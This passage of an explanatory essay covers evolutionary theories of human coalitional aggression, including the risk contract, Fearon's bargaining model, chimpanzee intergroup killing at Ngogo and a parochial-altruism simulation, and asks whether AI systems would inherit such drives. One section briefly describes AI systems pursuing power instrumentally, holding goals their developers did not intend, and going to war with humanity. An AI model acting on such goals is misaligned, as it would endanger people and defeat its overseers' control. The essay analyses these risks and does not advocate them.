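# Evolved human coalitional aggression, and whether AI systems lack it or inherit it

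## What coalitional aggression is and why it matters for AI conflict

Coalitional aggression is an attack that several individuals carry out together on another group or its members. Examples include village raids, gang killings and invasions. Many evolutionary psychologists think that people are good at this, and sometimes eager for it, because natural selection favoured ancestors who fought well in groups. AI systems have no such ancestry, and writers on AI risk disagree about whether that makes them less likely to fight, with one another or with people. Much of the dispute depends on an older question about how much human war comes from a liking for war and how much from the situation the two sides are in.

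### Coalitions, adaptations and motives

In *Coalitional Instincts*, the anthropologist John Tooby (2017) defined a coalition as a set of individuals whom members or outsiders take to share an identity, including a readiness to act as a unit and to defend joint interests. Left-handed people are a group but not a coalition, because they don't act as a unit. Tooby argued that coalitions evolved mainly to increase their members' power in conflicts with everybody else. He contrasted them with elephant seals, among whom one dominant male can keep the others from mating. The males ranked second and third could beat him if they attacked together, but they lack the mental abilities to coordinate. In a species that can coordinate, two can beat one and three can beat two, so rivals start to compete in numbers and cohesion.

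War by definition requires cooperation, because it is a fight between two coalitions and cannot happen unless each of them holds together. A fight between two people needs no cooperation, as Tooby and Cosmides (1988) pointed out in *The Evolution of War and its Cognitive Foundations*. Coalitional psychology is the set of evolved mental mechanisms that, on this view, people use to form groups, police their members and fight other groups. Lopez (2017) suggested in *The Evolutionary Psychology of War* that it may contain separate rules of thumb for attack and for defence. In-group favouritism (treating one's own people better than outsiders) is different from out-group hostility (wanting to harm outsiders). For example, a manager who favours applicants from her old college need not wish the others any harm.

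An adaptation is a trait that natural selection shaped because it helped its bearers leave descendants. Not every inherited trait is an adaptation. Blood, for example, is red because of the chemistry of haemoglobin, not because redness helped our ancestors reproduce. The review *Intergroup aggression in chimpanzees and war in nomadic hunter-gatherers* describes it as "unknown" whether people have adaptations for war in particular.

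The evolutionary reason for a behaviour also differs from the motive an individual feels. Newborn babies drink sugar water faster than plain water. The political scientist Rose McDermott (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on the current wars*, traces this to ancestors who survived famines better because they sought out calorie-dense foods. The baby drinks because it likes the taste and knows nothing about famine. People still like sugar where it is cheap and does harm.

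Tooby and Cosmides explain enthusiasm for war in the same way. Natural selection depends on the average result of a behaviour over many generations. If a large coalition attacks a small one, is sure to win, and shares the danger and the spoils fairly enough, joining in can leave attackers with more descendants on average, even though some of them die. Tooby and Cosmides call the terms of this arrangement the risk contract of war. Selection can then favour eagerness to join. The man who joins doesn't calculate the average. Tooby and Cosmides expect him to go because he feels eager, with little sense of his own danger.

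Someone can also attack without any eagerness, because he wants the land. His reason is instrumental, meaning that the attack serves some other goal.

AI systems lack the evolutionary reason for coalitional aggression. They could still have the motive, since a motive can have more than one origin. They could also have an instrumental reason for such aggression without the evolutionary reason or the motive.

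### Fearon's puzzle

War destroys lives and property, and both sides usually know beforehand that it will. They could instead agree on roughly the division that fighting would produce and share what the war would have consumed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that most of the standard explanations don't address why they fail to do so. Even if no world government stops states from attacking, and each side expects to gain more from war than it loses, a peaceful deal could still leave both sides better off than war would.

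In his model, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize of size 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and whoever wins, the war inflicts losses of *c*<sub>A</sub> on A and *c*<sub>B</sub> on B, measured against the value of the prize. War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. A prefers any share larger than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to fighting, and B prefers peace as long as A's share stays below *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The shares between those two figures, which both sides prefer to war, make up the bargaining range. Its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so larger expected losses from war widen the range of peaceful settlements.

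The result assumes that there is a true probability that A would win, that the sides can divide the prize finely, and that neither likes gambling for its own sake. It also assumes that fighting itself is a loss for both sides. Fearon makes an explicit exception for states that "enjoy the activity of fighting for its own sake", and the dispute about evolved aggression is largely about how often that exception applies.

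For example, if A would win a war with probability 0.6 and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A will therefore accept no less than 0.5 of the prize and B will concede no more than 0.7, so any share for A between those amounts avoids war.

Suppose that A enjoys fighting, and that the enjoyment is worth 0.15 of the prize. War is now worth 0.65 to A, and the range shrinks to 0.65–0.7. Peace is still possible, but B has to concede nearly as much as it would ever accept. If the enjoyment is worth 0.25, A demands at least 0.75. B would rather fight than concede more than 0.7, so no deal is possible, even if both sides are fully informed and honest. This happens whenever A's enjoyment exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting, here 0.2. A weaker enjoyment of fighting doesn't cause war by itself, but it leaves fewer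 deals that both sides would accept. Enjoyment of fighting is one of the conflict-prone preferences, as is spite, the willingness to accept a loss in order to harm someone else.

Some people do have tastes like this. In the Next Big Idea Club's *Why We Fight*, the economist Chris Blattman describes Chicago gang leaders who don't want gang wars, which are bad for drug sales, but who will accept the losses of fighting to avenge a brother or a friend.

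### What remains when nobody likes fighting

Without A's enjoyment, the range returns to 0.5–0.7. The two sides can still fail to reach a deal within it, or to keep one, and Fearon gives two main explanations for these failures.

One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not. If B believes that A's chance of winning is only 0.35, B will concede no more than 0.45, and A will refuse. A could tell B the truth, but B has good reason not to believe it, because a weak A would make the same claim to get better terms. Proving the claim can also reduce A's chance of winning. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence about the other side's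 forces than the Russians did. In Fearon's reading, they could not use it to persuade the Russians, because explaining how they planned to win would have made winning less likely.

The other explanation is the inability to commit. The two sides may agree about everything, including who would win, and still not trust each other to keep a bargain. Fearon's example is two gunslingers with no sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose in the running example that surprise matters, so that A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A now needs a share of at least 0.65 to refrain from attacking, while B will refrain only if A gets 0.55 or less, so no division keeps both sides from attacking. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large, and thinks they more commonly narrow the range of workable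 bargains and so aggravate other problems. A change in power can have a similar effect. A side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to today's terms, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

Fearon also considers indivisible prizes, such as a throne, as a cause of conflict, but he finds this explanation less convincing because the parties can usually add side payments or take turns. Powell (2006) goes further, arguing that such cases are really commitment problems.

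None of this requires anyone to enjoy a fight. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies both of Fearon's explanations to a conflict between people and AI systems whose strength is comparable, and he assumes throughout that both parties by and large act rationally. Blattman's own list of the causes of war, which Wiblin and Harris (2022) present in *Chris Blattman on the five reasons wars happen*, likewise puts an intrinsic desire for revenge in a different place from uncertainty and commitment problems. (His remaining two causes are leaders who bear few of the costs and plain misperception of the other side.)

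An AI system with no taste for fighting would still be exposed to the other causes of war. How much safer it would be depends on how much that taste contributes to war, and the causes interact. With the full range of 0.5–0.7, a deal still exists if B underrates A's chance of winning by up to 0.2. When A's enjoyment of fighting narrows the range to 0.65–0.7, an error of more than 0.05 rules out a deal. Removing the taste would therefore prevent some wars that a historian would attribute to miscalculation.

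### An evolutionary challenge to the model

McDermott thinks political scientists have taken too much of this for granted. What people count as a cost and how much risk they will accept depend on human psychology, which she argues natural selection helped to shape. She writes that Fearon treats war as costly and states as largely averse to risk. But experiments on prospect theory, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, show that people's willingness to take risks depends on whether they see themselves as gaining or losing. Evolved motives can also make destruction seem worthwhile to the person who inflicts it. Her most extreme case is the suicide bomber whose organisation will support his family. By an economist's standard he has usually made a terrible bargain, but his relatives, who carry many of the same genes, may benefit.

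She slightly overstates Fearon's assumption, since he allows for sides that are risk-neutral as well as risk-averse. Her objection still holds, because the bargaining range he guarantees can disappear if one side prefers to gamble. Fearon recognized this too, comparing such a leader to a compulsive gambler. He doubted that there had been many, though he thought Hitler might have been one. They disagree about how common these preferences are, which can't be settled with algebra.

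McDermott argues that evolved psychology gives humans the capacity for war, above all the ability to form large coalitions with little effort, but that circumstances such as a threat to territory or an ambitious leader trigger war. Her examples are Ukraine and Gaza. In both wars, she argues, each side believes that the other gives too little weight to its welfare, and the resulting anger makes concessions harder. In Gaza, both sides also consider the land sacred, so an offer of money for it provokes outrage rather than the bargaining an economist might expect.

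She presents the two wars as illustrations, not full case studies, and they can't show how much the evolved part of her explanation adds. Some of her material fits Fearon's explanation just as well. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil in return for security assurances, and she quotes the historian Mary Sarotte's report that Ukrainian diplomats never expected Russia to honour them. This is a commitment problem that parties with no evolutionary history would also face.

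### Where AI systems come in

Most of the systems in this debate are language models, which developers build in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of mostly human writing, including war memoirs, propaganda and peace treaties. In post-training, developers change how the model behaves by showing it examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, which makes an output more likely if it earned a high score from a human rater, another model or an automatic test of whether the task succeeded. An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and set to work towards a goal over many steps. Several agents can exchange messages and work together, so engineering can give machines the ability to act jointly, which McDermott traces to natural selection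 in people. Goldstein stresses that an AI system acquires its goals indirectly through training, rather than having developers write them in, and that they may not be the goals its developers intended.

There are four main positions on what this means for AI systems. The first, an optimistic one, is that they will have no drive to dominate or fight unless somebody gives them one, because natural selection did not make them. The second, a common reply to the first, is that conflict doesn't require such a drive, because a system with almost any goal can have instrumental reasons to seek power and can fail to reach or keep a bargain for the reasons Fearon gave. The third is that AI systems inherit the human drives, or habits that work much like them, from the human text they train on. The fourth is that competition among AI systems would produce the drives again by acting as a selection pressure,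 a process that keeps or copies some variants more than others because of how they behave.

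## The case that natural selection built a psychology for war

The optimistic position on AI assumes that natural selection gave people a readiness to fight that machines don't share. The most detailed account of how selection could have done so is the risk contract of war, which Tooby and Cosmides presented at a conference in 1988. It circulated as a technical report for decades and appeared in a journal only in 2025. In a note to the journal version, quoted in the Substack essay *War. What is it good for?*, Cosmides remembered the "shock and wonder" on Tooby's face when he saw that selection could favour starting an attack even if the attackers were likely to die.

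Their argument is theoretical. Much of the evidence that selection really worked this way comes from chimpanzees.

### Why so few animals attack in groups

Elephant seals are only one of many species in which excluded males could gain by joining forces against a dominant one. Hanuman langurs, a kind of monkey, are another. Yet such alliances are rare. When Tooby and Cosmides wrote, they knew of only two vertebrate species whose males fought in coalitions of more than four, chimpanzees and humans, though they thought that bonobos and dolphins might belong on the list. (They set social insects aside, because selection works differently on them.)

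They attribute the rarity to the mental difficulty of the task. An animal that hangs back while its partners fight avoids injury. If it still gets a full share of the winnings, it does better than the fighters, and over generations its descendants replace theirs. Joint attack can therefore last only if the fighters notice who is shirking and either punish the shirkers or keep them from the spoils. Keeping track of one partner is manageable, but each member of a raiding party has to track several others at once, in confusing conditions and with little information.

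The species on the list are among the most socially intelligent animals known, which fits this explanation. But the list is too short to rule out many alternatives.

### How deaths drop out of the average

Suppose that the attackers can keep shirkers in line. Tooby and Cosmides then give four conditions under which selection favours joining an attack almost regardless of how many attackers die:

- the attackers are sure to win;
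- the risk of death falls on them at random, so that nobody knows beforehand who will die;
- they divide the gains fairly;
- the survivors take over all the reproductive opportunities that the dead leave behind.

For example, suppose ten men hold ten units of reproductive opportunity, where one unit is the number of children a man could expect to father if the group stayed at peace. Victory over a neighbouring group adds five units, and the survivors share all fifteen. If nobody dies, each man ends up with 1.5. If two die, each of the eight survivors has 1.875 and the dead men have nothing, so the average for the original ten is still 1.5. The average stays the same however many die, as long as at least one man survives.

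| Attackers who die | Share of each survivor | Average for the original ten | Average if each dead man's own unit is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.875 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Tooby and Cosmides gave no mathematical model, but *War. What is it good for?* presents a small one as a lottery. A team of *T* players competes for a prize *K*, and each player survives to collect with probability *s*. About *sT* players survive, so each survivor gets *K*/(*sT*). Before the game, a player's expected payoff if the team wins is *s* × *K*/(*sT*) = *K*/*T*, which does not depend on the survival rate. If the team wins with probability *p*, the overall expected payoff is *pK*/*T*.

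However, the lottery leaves out the children a man would have had at home if he hadn't died on a raid. A player who drops out loses only a one-dollar entry fee. Tooby and Cosmides therefore need the fourth condition, that the dead man's comrades gain what he loses, so that his death doesn't lower the average.

Attacking can be worthwhile even when victory is uncertain. If defeat leaves the ten men with an average of 0.4, attacking is better than staying at home when 1.5*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, where *p* is the chance of winning. That requires *p* to be more than about 55 percent, or about 67 percent if defeat means losing everything. Tooby and Cosmides thought that ancestral raiders could often be confident of such odds, because the larger band usually wins a fight between small bands.

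The randomness of the risk matters more. If we ignore any benefit to his relatives, a man who knows he will be the one to die gets nothing by going and one unit by staying home, so he should refuse however large the prize. Even a man with a 50 percent chance of being one of two who die should refuse, because he can expect only 0.94 units by going.

The fourth condition looks like the weakest. If children depend on their father's work, his comrades can't simply replace him. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which a man's death destroys everything he would have had at home. Five deaths then cancel the gain from victory, and a sixth makes the attack a net loss. Tooby and Cosmides conceded that fathers' work probably mattered in human evolution, but replied that male hunter-gatherers seem to consume about as much as they produce, so a band could often spare some of them.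 They inferred that war may be most advantageous when food is plentiful, contrary to the common idea that people fight because of scarcity. Much of this reply depends on the claim about consumption, for which they cited one collection of studies from 1968.

The example includes only two groups, but one surviving man could hardly defend fifteen units against a third. Tooby and Cosmides considered this the most significant harm that casualties do to the men of a winning coalition, which may become weaker than its other neighbours and be attacked in turn.

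### Enforcing the contract

Suppose that one of the ten men stays at home and two of the nine who fight are killed. If he still gets an equal share, he receives 1.875 units without risk, while each fighter could expect only about 1.46, so shirking leaves him better off. An unfair division also breaks the contract. If a leader survives and takes seven of the fifteen units, the other nine men average 0.89, and they would have done better to stay at home.

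A group that excludes shirkers has fewer fighters, which is dangerous if numbers decide who wins. Tooby and Cosmides therefore expected groups to force people to take part, and they interpreted modern hostility towards pacifists and draft evaders this way. *War. What is it good for?* adds the example of pirate crews. Pirates had no state to enforce their agreements, but they fixed each man's share of the plunder in advance and punished cowardice, often with death.

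Punishing people takes effort and is risky, so people are tempted to leave it to somebody else. Boyd and Richerson, who study cultural evolution, thought this problem so severe that they doubted whether natural selection could produce large coalitions, and they preferred a cultural explanation. Tooby and Cosmides replied that some men have more at stake than others, for instance because they have many relatives in the group, and may gain enough to make punishing worthwhile. They added that a threat has to be carried out only if somebody defies it, and that a leader can pressure a few followers to punish for him. They drew on the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's fieldwork, in which the leader of the largest family group was always the village headman. Nobody there tried to make men attack villages where they had close kin, presumably because the men would have resisted too strongly.

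These replies are only a sketch of how a band with a dominant family could enforce the contract, since Tooby and Cosmides left the full analysis for later work. Other theorists appeal to selection between whole groups instead.

### What the theory predicts about people

The theory predicts that people will be enthusiastic about war when their side is clearly larger. Ancestral coalitions had dozens of members, or at most hundreds, so seeing a thousand people on one's own side would have meant almost certain victory. Tooby and Cosmides suggested that a modern crowd may therefore inspire far more confidence than is warranted, because people in it cannot see the millions on the enemy's side.

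When some men in a force look certain to die, they can gain nothing more from the contract and should panic and run. Routs do happen in war, but ordinary fear of death would also produce them, so they aren't strong evidence for a specialized mechanism.

Attack and defence should also feel different. If a village beats off a raid, everyone in it benefits, including those who hid, so the temptation to shirk is greater than in a raid. People should therefore condemn a man who won't defend his village more harshly than one who won't join a raid. Tooby and Cosmides thought they do, and Lopez later proposed, similarly, that people have separate rules of thumb for attack and defence.

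The theory also predicts a difference between the sexes. A man can father more children if he gains access to more women, but a woman gains little from access to more men. And when a woman dies, no survivor can have the children she would have had, so each death lowers the group's total. *Groups in Mind*, a later chapter by Tooby and Cosmides, adds that men have about 75 percent more upper-body strength than women, and reports that stronger men get angry more easily and approve more of war as a way to settle disputes. A man's strength has little bearing on whether a modern war would benefit his country, so the link between strength and approval at least suggests an evolved origin. Upbringing could also produce it, if strong boys learn early that force works.

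In the same chapter they distinguish two motives for aggression, anger and hate. They describe anger as a response to someone who gives too little weight to one's welfare. The angry person bargains by threatening to do harm or withdraw help until he gets better treatment. They describe hate as a response to people whose existence seems to do one more harm than good, and they expect it to be stronger when one's own side is powerful and one's allies share it. In Fearon's model, anger can lead to a deal, but hate narrows the bargaining range because it makes the other side's destruction valuable in itself.

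Some of this can be tested experimentally. In *Evidence from Over 30 Studies*, Bartusevičius, Aminihajibashi and colleagues (2026) ran cognitive psychology experiments with about 12,000 participants. They concluded that people have specialized mechanisms for detecting, counting and assessing threats from coalitions, as one would expect if small-scale war had been a regular part of human evolution. But people can be good at noticing a hostile group without wanting to attack one, so the result bears more directly on defence than on the eagerness that the risk contract predicts.

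Work on how people classify strangers has a similar limit. UCSB's *Coalitional Psychology*, an overview of research by Tooby, Cosmides and their colleagues, describes experiments in which participants noticed and remembered a person's race far less than usual when it gave no clue to whose side he was on. This suggests that the mind tracks alliances and uses race only as a cue to them. But tracking alliances would have helped our ancestors in hunting, marriage and village politics as well as in war.

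### Wrangham's hypothesis

The primatologist Richard Wrangham developed a related theory by comparing people with chimpanzees. Under his imbalance-of-power hypothesis, the killing of neighbours requires hostility between groups and occasions when one party outnumbers the other so heavily that it can attack with almost no risk. Each death weakens the rival group in later contests over land and food, so a tendency to look for safe opportunities to kill would leave the killers with more descendants.

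Chimpanzees meet both conditions. Members of a community travel in small parties that form and dissolve during the day, so a patrol of males will sometimes come across a lone chimpanzee from a neighbouring community.

Wrangham's attackers need much less courage than those of Tooby and Cosmides, who join a fight in which some of them will die at random. *Groups in Mind* suggests that weapons explain the difference. Chimpanzees fight unarmed and at close quarters, so those who strike most are also struck most, and the risk is not random. A spear or an arrow may hit anyone, and it can disable a man before he has time to withdraw. Weapons would therefore have brought human fighting closer to the second condition of the risk contract. If this is right, studying chimpanzees can test Wrangham's hypothesis but can only partly test the risk contract.

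When researchers played a strange male's call from a loudspeaker, chimpanzee parties with three or more males approached and those with fewer males held back, according to the review *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*. The review also reports that in nine communities from five populations, death rates from attacks between communities ranged from 69 to 287 per 100,000 individuals a year. These rates are comparable to those for killing between groups in small-scale human societies.

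Mountain gorillas are a more ambiguous case. For most of the time researchers studied one population, they saw no severe attacks by coalitions. Such attacks began after many of the gorillas had come to live in groups with several adult males, according to *Observations of severe and lethal coalitionary attacks in wild mountain gorillas*. The attackers outnumbered their victims, as Wrangham's hypothesis predicts. But if gorillas can start attacking in coalitions when their group structure changes, perhaps an intelligent and competitive animal doesn't need a special adaptation to do so.

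### What killing did for the Ngogo chimpanzees

Selection can favour killing neighbours only if killers have, on average, more surviving offspring. The best evidence on this comes from Ngogo, a chimpanzee community in Uganda's Kibale National Park that researchers have followed since 1995. In *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025) examined what happened after Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups between 1998 and 2008. Thirteen of the victims had lived to the north-east. In 2009 the Ngogo chimpanzees moved into that area and enlarged their territory by 22 percent.

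Females had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after it. Wood and colleagues started the second period eight months after the expansion to allow for pregnancy. The number and ages of the community's females also changed, but in a model that accounted for age, a female was still more than twice as likely to give birth in a given year after the expansion. An infant's chance of dying before the age of three fell from 41 percent to 8 percent. With both changes combined, the number of offspring that a female who lived to 50 could expect to reach the age of three rose from 2.2 to 7.4.

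Wood and colleagues suggest that the females ate better and had less competition for food. Killing the neighbours may also have protected the infants directly, since chimpanzees from other groups often kill infants. The researchers also compared the share of trees in fruit month by month and found that it was no higher after the expansion, which counts against the obvious alternative explanation, a run of good fruit harvests.

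These effects are large, but they come from one expansion by one community, with no similar community that didn't expand for comparison. The infant death rates are based on few births, and the estimate of how much riskier the earlier period was ranges from 1.5 times to more than 21 times. The study also compares the community with its own past, but doesn't compare the killers with males who stayed out of the fighting. Ngogo males fathered all of the community's infants, so the males gained as a group, but a male who avoided patrols might have gained just as much as one who joined them. The birth figures therefore can't show how chimpanzees overcome the shirking problem.

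### The Ngogo community turns on itself

The community kept growing and then split. Before 2015, its members had moved freely between clusters, and males from different clusters had patrolled and fought outsiders together. When the clusters met in June 2015, chimpanzees from the Central cluster screamed at those from the Western cluster, fought them and chased them away (The New York Times, 2026). Five adult males had died the year before, and the anthropologist Aaron Sandel, who led the study of the split, suspects that friendships some of them had formed had held the clusters together.

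By 2018 a chimpanzee community in Uganda had split into two groups with separate territories, a Western group of 83 and a Central group of 107, according to UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026). Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) reports that over the next six years the Western group attacked the Central group 24 times and killed at least seven adult males and 17 infants. Another 14 adolescent or adult Central males disappeared. They had shown no signs of illness, according to Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a 'civil war'*, so the Western group may have killed some of them too. By April 2026 the death count had reached 28, all in the Central group.

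The smaller group did the killing, which fits poorly with a simple version of Wrangham's hypothesis. The anthropologist Kevin Lee, quoted in Arizona State University's *Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'* (2026), calls the Western group the more cohesive of the two. He says it has now reversed its numerical disadvantage and pushed the Central group out of much of the territory they once shared.

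The hypothesis, however, concerns the numbers present at an attack, not the size of the whole community. National Geographic's *Why chimp friends turned into foes in an unprecedented 'civil war'* describes Western chimpanzees marching in single file to look for victims at the edge of their territory. A patrol that finds a lone male there has the kind of advantage Wrangham had in mind, even if the patrol comes from the smaller community. But the Central group had more members, and its parties must sometimes have met lone Western chimpanzees. If they didn't attack them, safe odds can't be the whole explanation. Cohesion may matter as much, and so may whatever made the Western males more aggressive to begin with.

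These chimpanzees had no language, religion or ethnic identity to divide them, and many of the victims had been their attackers' companions for years. Sandel suggests that in human conflicts, too, such differences may matter less than broken relationships. He also warns against calling the split a civil war.

### Did people cause the killing?

The only earlier report of a community dividing in this way came from Gombe in Tanzania. According to Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*, the males of one faction killed an adult female and all six males of the other in the 1970s. The primatologist Jane Goodall had been giving the chimpanzees bananas for years, and critics suspected that competition over the food had made them violent.

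The anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson makes the fullest case of this kind in *Chimpanzees, War, and History* (2023), where he argues that lethal attacks between chimpanzee groups result from human disturbance and are not an evolved strategy. If he is right, fieldworkers have been studying animals under abnormal pressure, and their results are weak evidence of what selection favoured. *Quitting the hominid fight club*, a commentary in Scientific American, likewise calls the evidence for innate warfare flimsy in chimpanzees and even weaker in humans.

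In 2014, Michael Wilson and colleagues tested whether disturbance causes the violence by comparing killing rates across study sites. Killing rates rose with the number of males in a community and with population density, but not with disturbance. This fits Wrangham's hypothesis, because more males can form larger patrols and crowded communities meet more often.

The comparison weakens Ferguson's argument but doesn't quite refute it. Density can reflect human activity, for instance if logging pushes several communities into what is left of a forest. The pattern also has exceptions. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* reports on the Rekambo community in Gabon, which had only seven or eight adult males. Its members killed 0.8 neighbours a year, more than any other community in long-term studies except Ngogo, even though some of the others had more males.

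Ngogo is harder for Ferguson to explain. Researchers never fed these chimpanzees, the forest is relatively undisturbed and no human settlements border their territory, yet they killed at the highest rate in Wilson's comparison. Their community has also now split, as Gombe's did but on a larger scale. Many had dismissed the Gombe split as a result of researchers feeding the chimpanzees bananas. Human disturbance is unlikely to explain both the killings and the split at Ngogo, though it may have made violence worse at other sites.

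### From chimpanzees to people

Even if chimpanzees evolved to kill their neighbours, people may not have. Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, and they often spend long periods with members of other groups. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* describes an exception, and bonobos do sometimes fight seriously, but much less often than chimpanzees do. One could argue equally well from bonobos that people descend from tolerant apes.

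The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about six million years ago, and nobody knows which of its living relatives it resembled. Humans and chimpanzees could have inherited group killing from it, or they could have evolved the behaviour separately because both came to live in communities that split into small parties. *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* reports the first such killing by chimpanzees on the savannah, in a landscape like the one where early humans probably lived. The case shows that the behaviour isn't confined to dense forest, but not whether it was inherited or evolved separately. Wood and colleagues call the importance of such processes in human evolution an open question. The human evidence, mainly from archaeology and studies of hunter-gatherers, is also disputed.

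Chimpanzee attacks are also much simpler than human raids. Chimpanzees can't discuss a target or agree on a plan. *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* argues that this is why they make unprovoked gang attacks only on other groups, where any outsider will do as a victim and nobody has to say who is on whose side. People can agree to kill a particular man in their own village and can persuade others to join a war that none of them had thought of starting.

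Glowacki, Wilson and Wrangham, in *The evolutionary anthropology of war*, describe war as a strategy that coalitions of males use to acquire and defend what they need to reproduce. They trace it to several evolved mechanisms, such as xenophobia and a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group, which together produce war in some circumstances but not others. Wrangham doesn't claim that humans have an instinct for war.

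## Why individuals would take risks for their group: parochial altruism and status

Glowacki, Wilson and Wrangham list a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group among the mechanisms that together produce war. Natural selection should usually remove such a trait because of the free-rider problem, in which members who stay at home can share the gains without the risk. The risk contract addresses this problem by denying shirkers a share of the spoils. Raiders can do this with captured cattle, but when they drive a rival group off its land, they can't easily keep a man who stayed in camp from hunting there too.

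Suppose each of 26 people can give up 0.01 units of reproductive success to produce 0.02 units, which the whole group shares equally. If everyone gives, each person gains a net 0.01 units. But each giver gets back only a 26th of the 0.02 units he produces, less than 0.001, so he does better to keep his 0.01 whatever the others do. In a war, people who hold back also make defeat more likely. The review *Intergroup conflict* points out that this can leave the whole group worse off, including the free-riders.

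### Choi and Bowles's simulation

Darwin suggested that tribes with more courageous and loyal members would defeat their rivals and spread. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) used a computer simulation to test whether such competition could outweigh the free-rider's advantage. They used the term "parochial altruism" for making sacrifices to help one's own group while being hostile to other groups.

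Their simulated population has 20 groups, each with 26 members of one generation. Counting all ages, that is about 78 people, or three foraging bands. Each individual has two genes. One makes its bearer an altruist or not, and the other makes him parochial (hostile to outsiders) or tolerant. This gives four types:

| Type | Pays to help the group | Trades with tolerant outsiders | Fights |
|---|---|---|---|
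| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |

Parochial non-altruists dislike outsiders but won't risk death for their group.

In Choi and Bowles's model, each group meets one other group every generation. The chance that the meeting is peaceful is the share of tolerant members in one group multiplied by the share in the other, so if 90 percent of each group is tolerant, the chance is 81 percent. In a peaceful meeting, tolerant members gain a little from trade with each tolerant member of the other group. If the meeting is hostile, nobody gains from trade, and war may follow. The probability of war equals the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists, because Choi and Bowles assume that evenly matched groups avoid fighting.

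*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* gives the remaining rules. The side with more fighters wins with a probability of one half plus half the difference between the two sides' shares of fighters, and otherwise the war is a draw. Each fighter on either side has a 14 percent chance of dying. After a defeat, each surviving member of the losing group dies with a probability of 2.5 times that difference, and children of the winners take the empty places.

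For example, suppose parochial altruists make up 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, and everyone else is a tolerant non-altruist. A meeting between the groups has a 72 percent chance of turning hostile, and a hostile meeting has a 30 percent chance of leading to war. A wins 65 percent of these wars. When it does, it loses about two of its 26 people, B loses about twenty, and A's children take over most of B's territory.

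At home, altruists give up 0.01 to produce 0.02 for the group, as in the example with 26 people. Individuals then reproduce in proportion to their share of their group's payoffs, and a quarter of the new generation moves to another group.

Neither altruism nor parochialism can spread alone. Tolerant altruists make sacrifices for their group, but the group has no more children as a result, because its size is fixed unless it conquers territory. Parochial non-altruists lose the gains from trade and conquer no territory. Parochial altruists, who do the fighting, have both disadvantages and may also die in battle. In most states of the simulated population, a fighter would expect more descendants if he switched to another type, even though his group would then be slightly more likely to lose. But his group can replace its neighbours. Evenly matched groups avoid war, so when wars happen, groups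 with many fighters mostly defeat groups with few. The children who take over the losers' land disproportionately have fighters as parents.

The simulation started with no altruism or parochialism and ran for 50,000 generations. The population spent most of that time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful condition, about 15 percent of individuals had each trait, 4 percent had both, and 24 percent of meetings were hostile. In the warlike condition, about 85 percent had each trait, two-thirds had both, and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. Chance occasionally moved the population from one condition to the other, and the change from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

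In the warlike condition, war killed 3.6 percent of the population in each generation, less than a third of the rate that Choi and Bowles took from archaeology and studies of small-scale societies. Larger groups and more migration made the groups more alike, which reduced both war and parochial altruism.

Some of the model's assumptions make altruism harder to evolve. Mating within groups is random, for instance, and parents pass on the two genes independently. Others make the model's result more likely. Only individuals with both traits fight, so the model builds in the traits' dependence on each other. If hostile non-altruists could raid for loot, hostility could spread without altruism. The groups also can't bargain, whereas in Fearon's model, a group that expected to lose 20 of its 26 members would hand over land to avoid the war.

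Choi and Bowles acknowledge that there is no evidence that their two genes exist. They cite evidence for the behaviour from an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people could pay to punish someone who had treated a third person ungenerously. When the victim belonged to their own language group, participants punished outsiders more severely than members of that group. The punishment cost its target three times as much as it cost the punisher, so punishing an outsider improved the relative position of the punisher's group. Either natural selection or upbringing could have produced this behaviour. Choi and Bowles note that teaching can redirect or even override human parochialism.

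### Whether ancestral wars were deadly enough

Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, compared the model's requirements with data. He calculated the largest cost that an altruistic trait could impose on its bearer and still spread through war. With his estimate of how often groups fight, it comes to

*c*<sub>max</sub> = 4*δλ* × (*F*/(1 − *F*) + 1/*n*).

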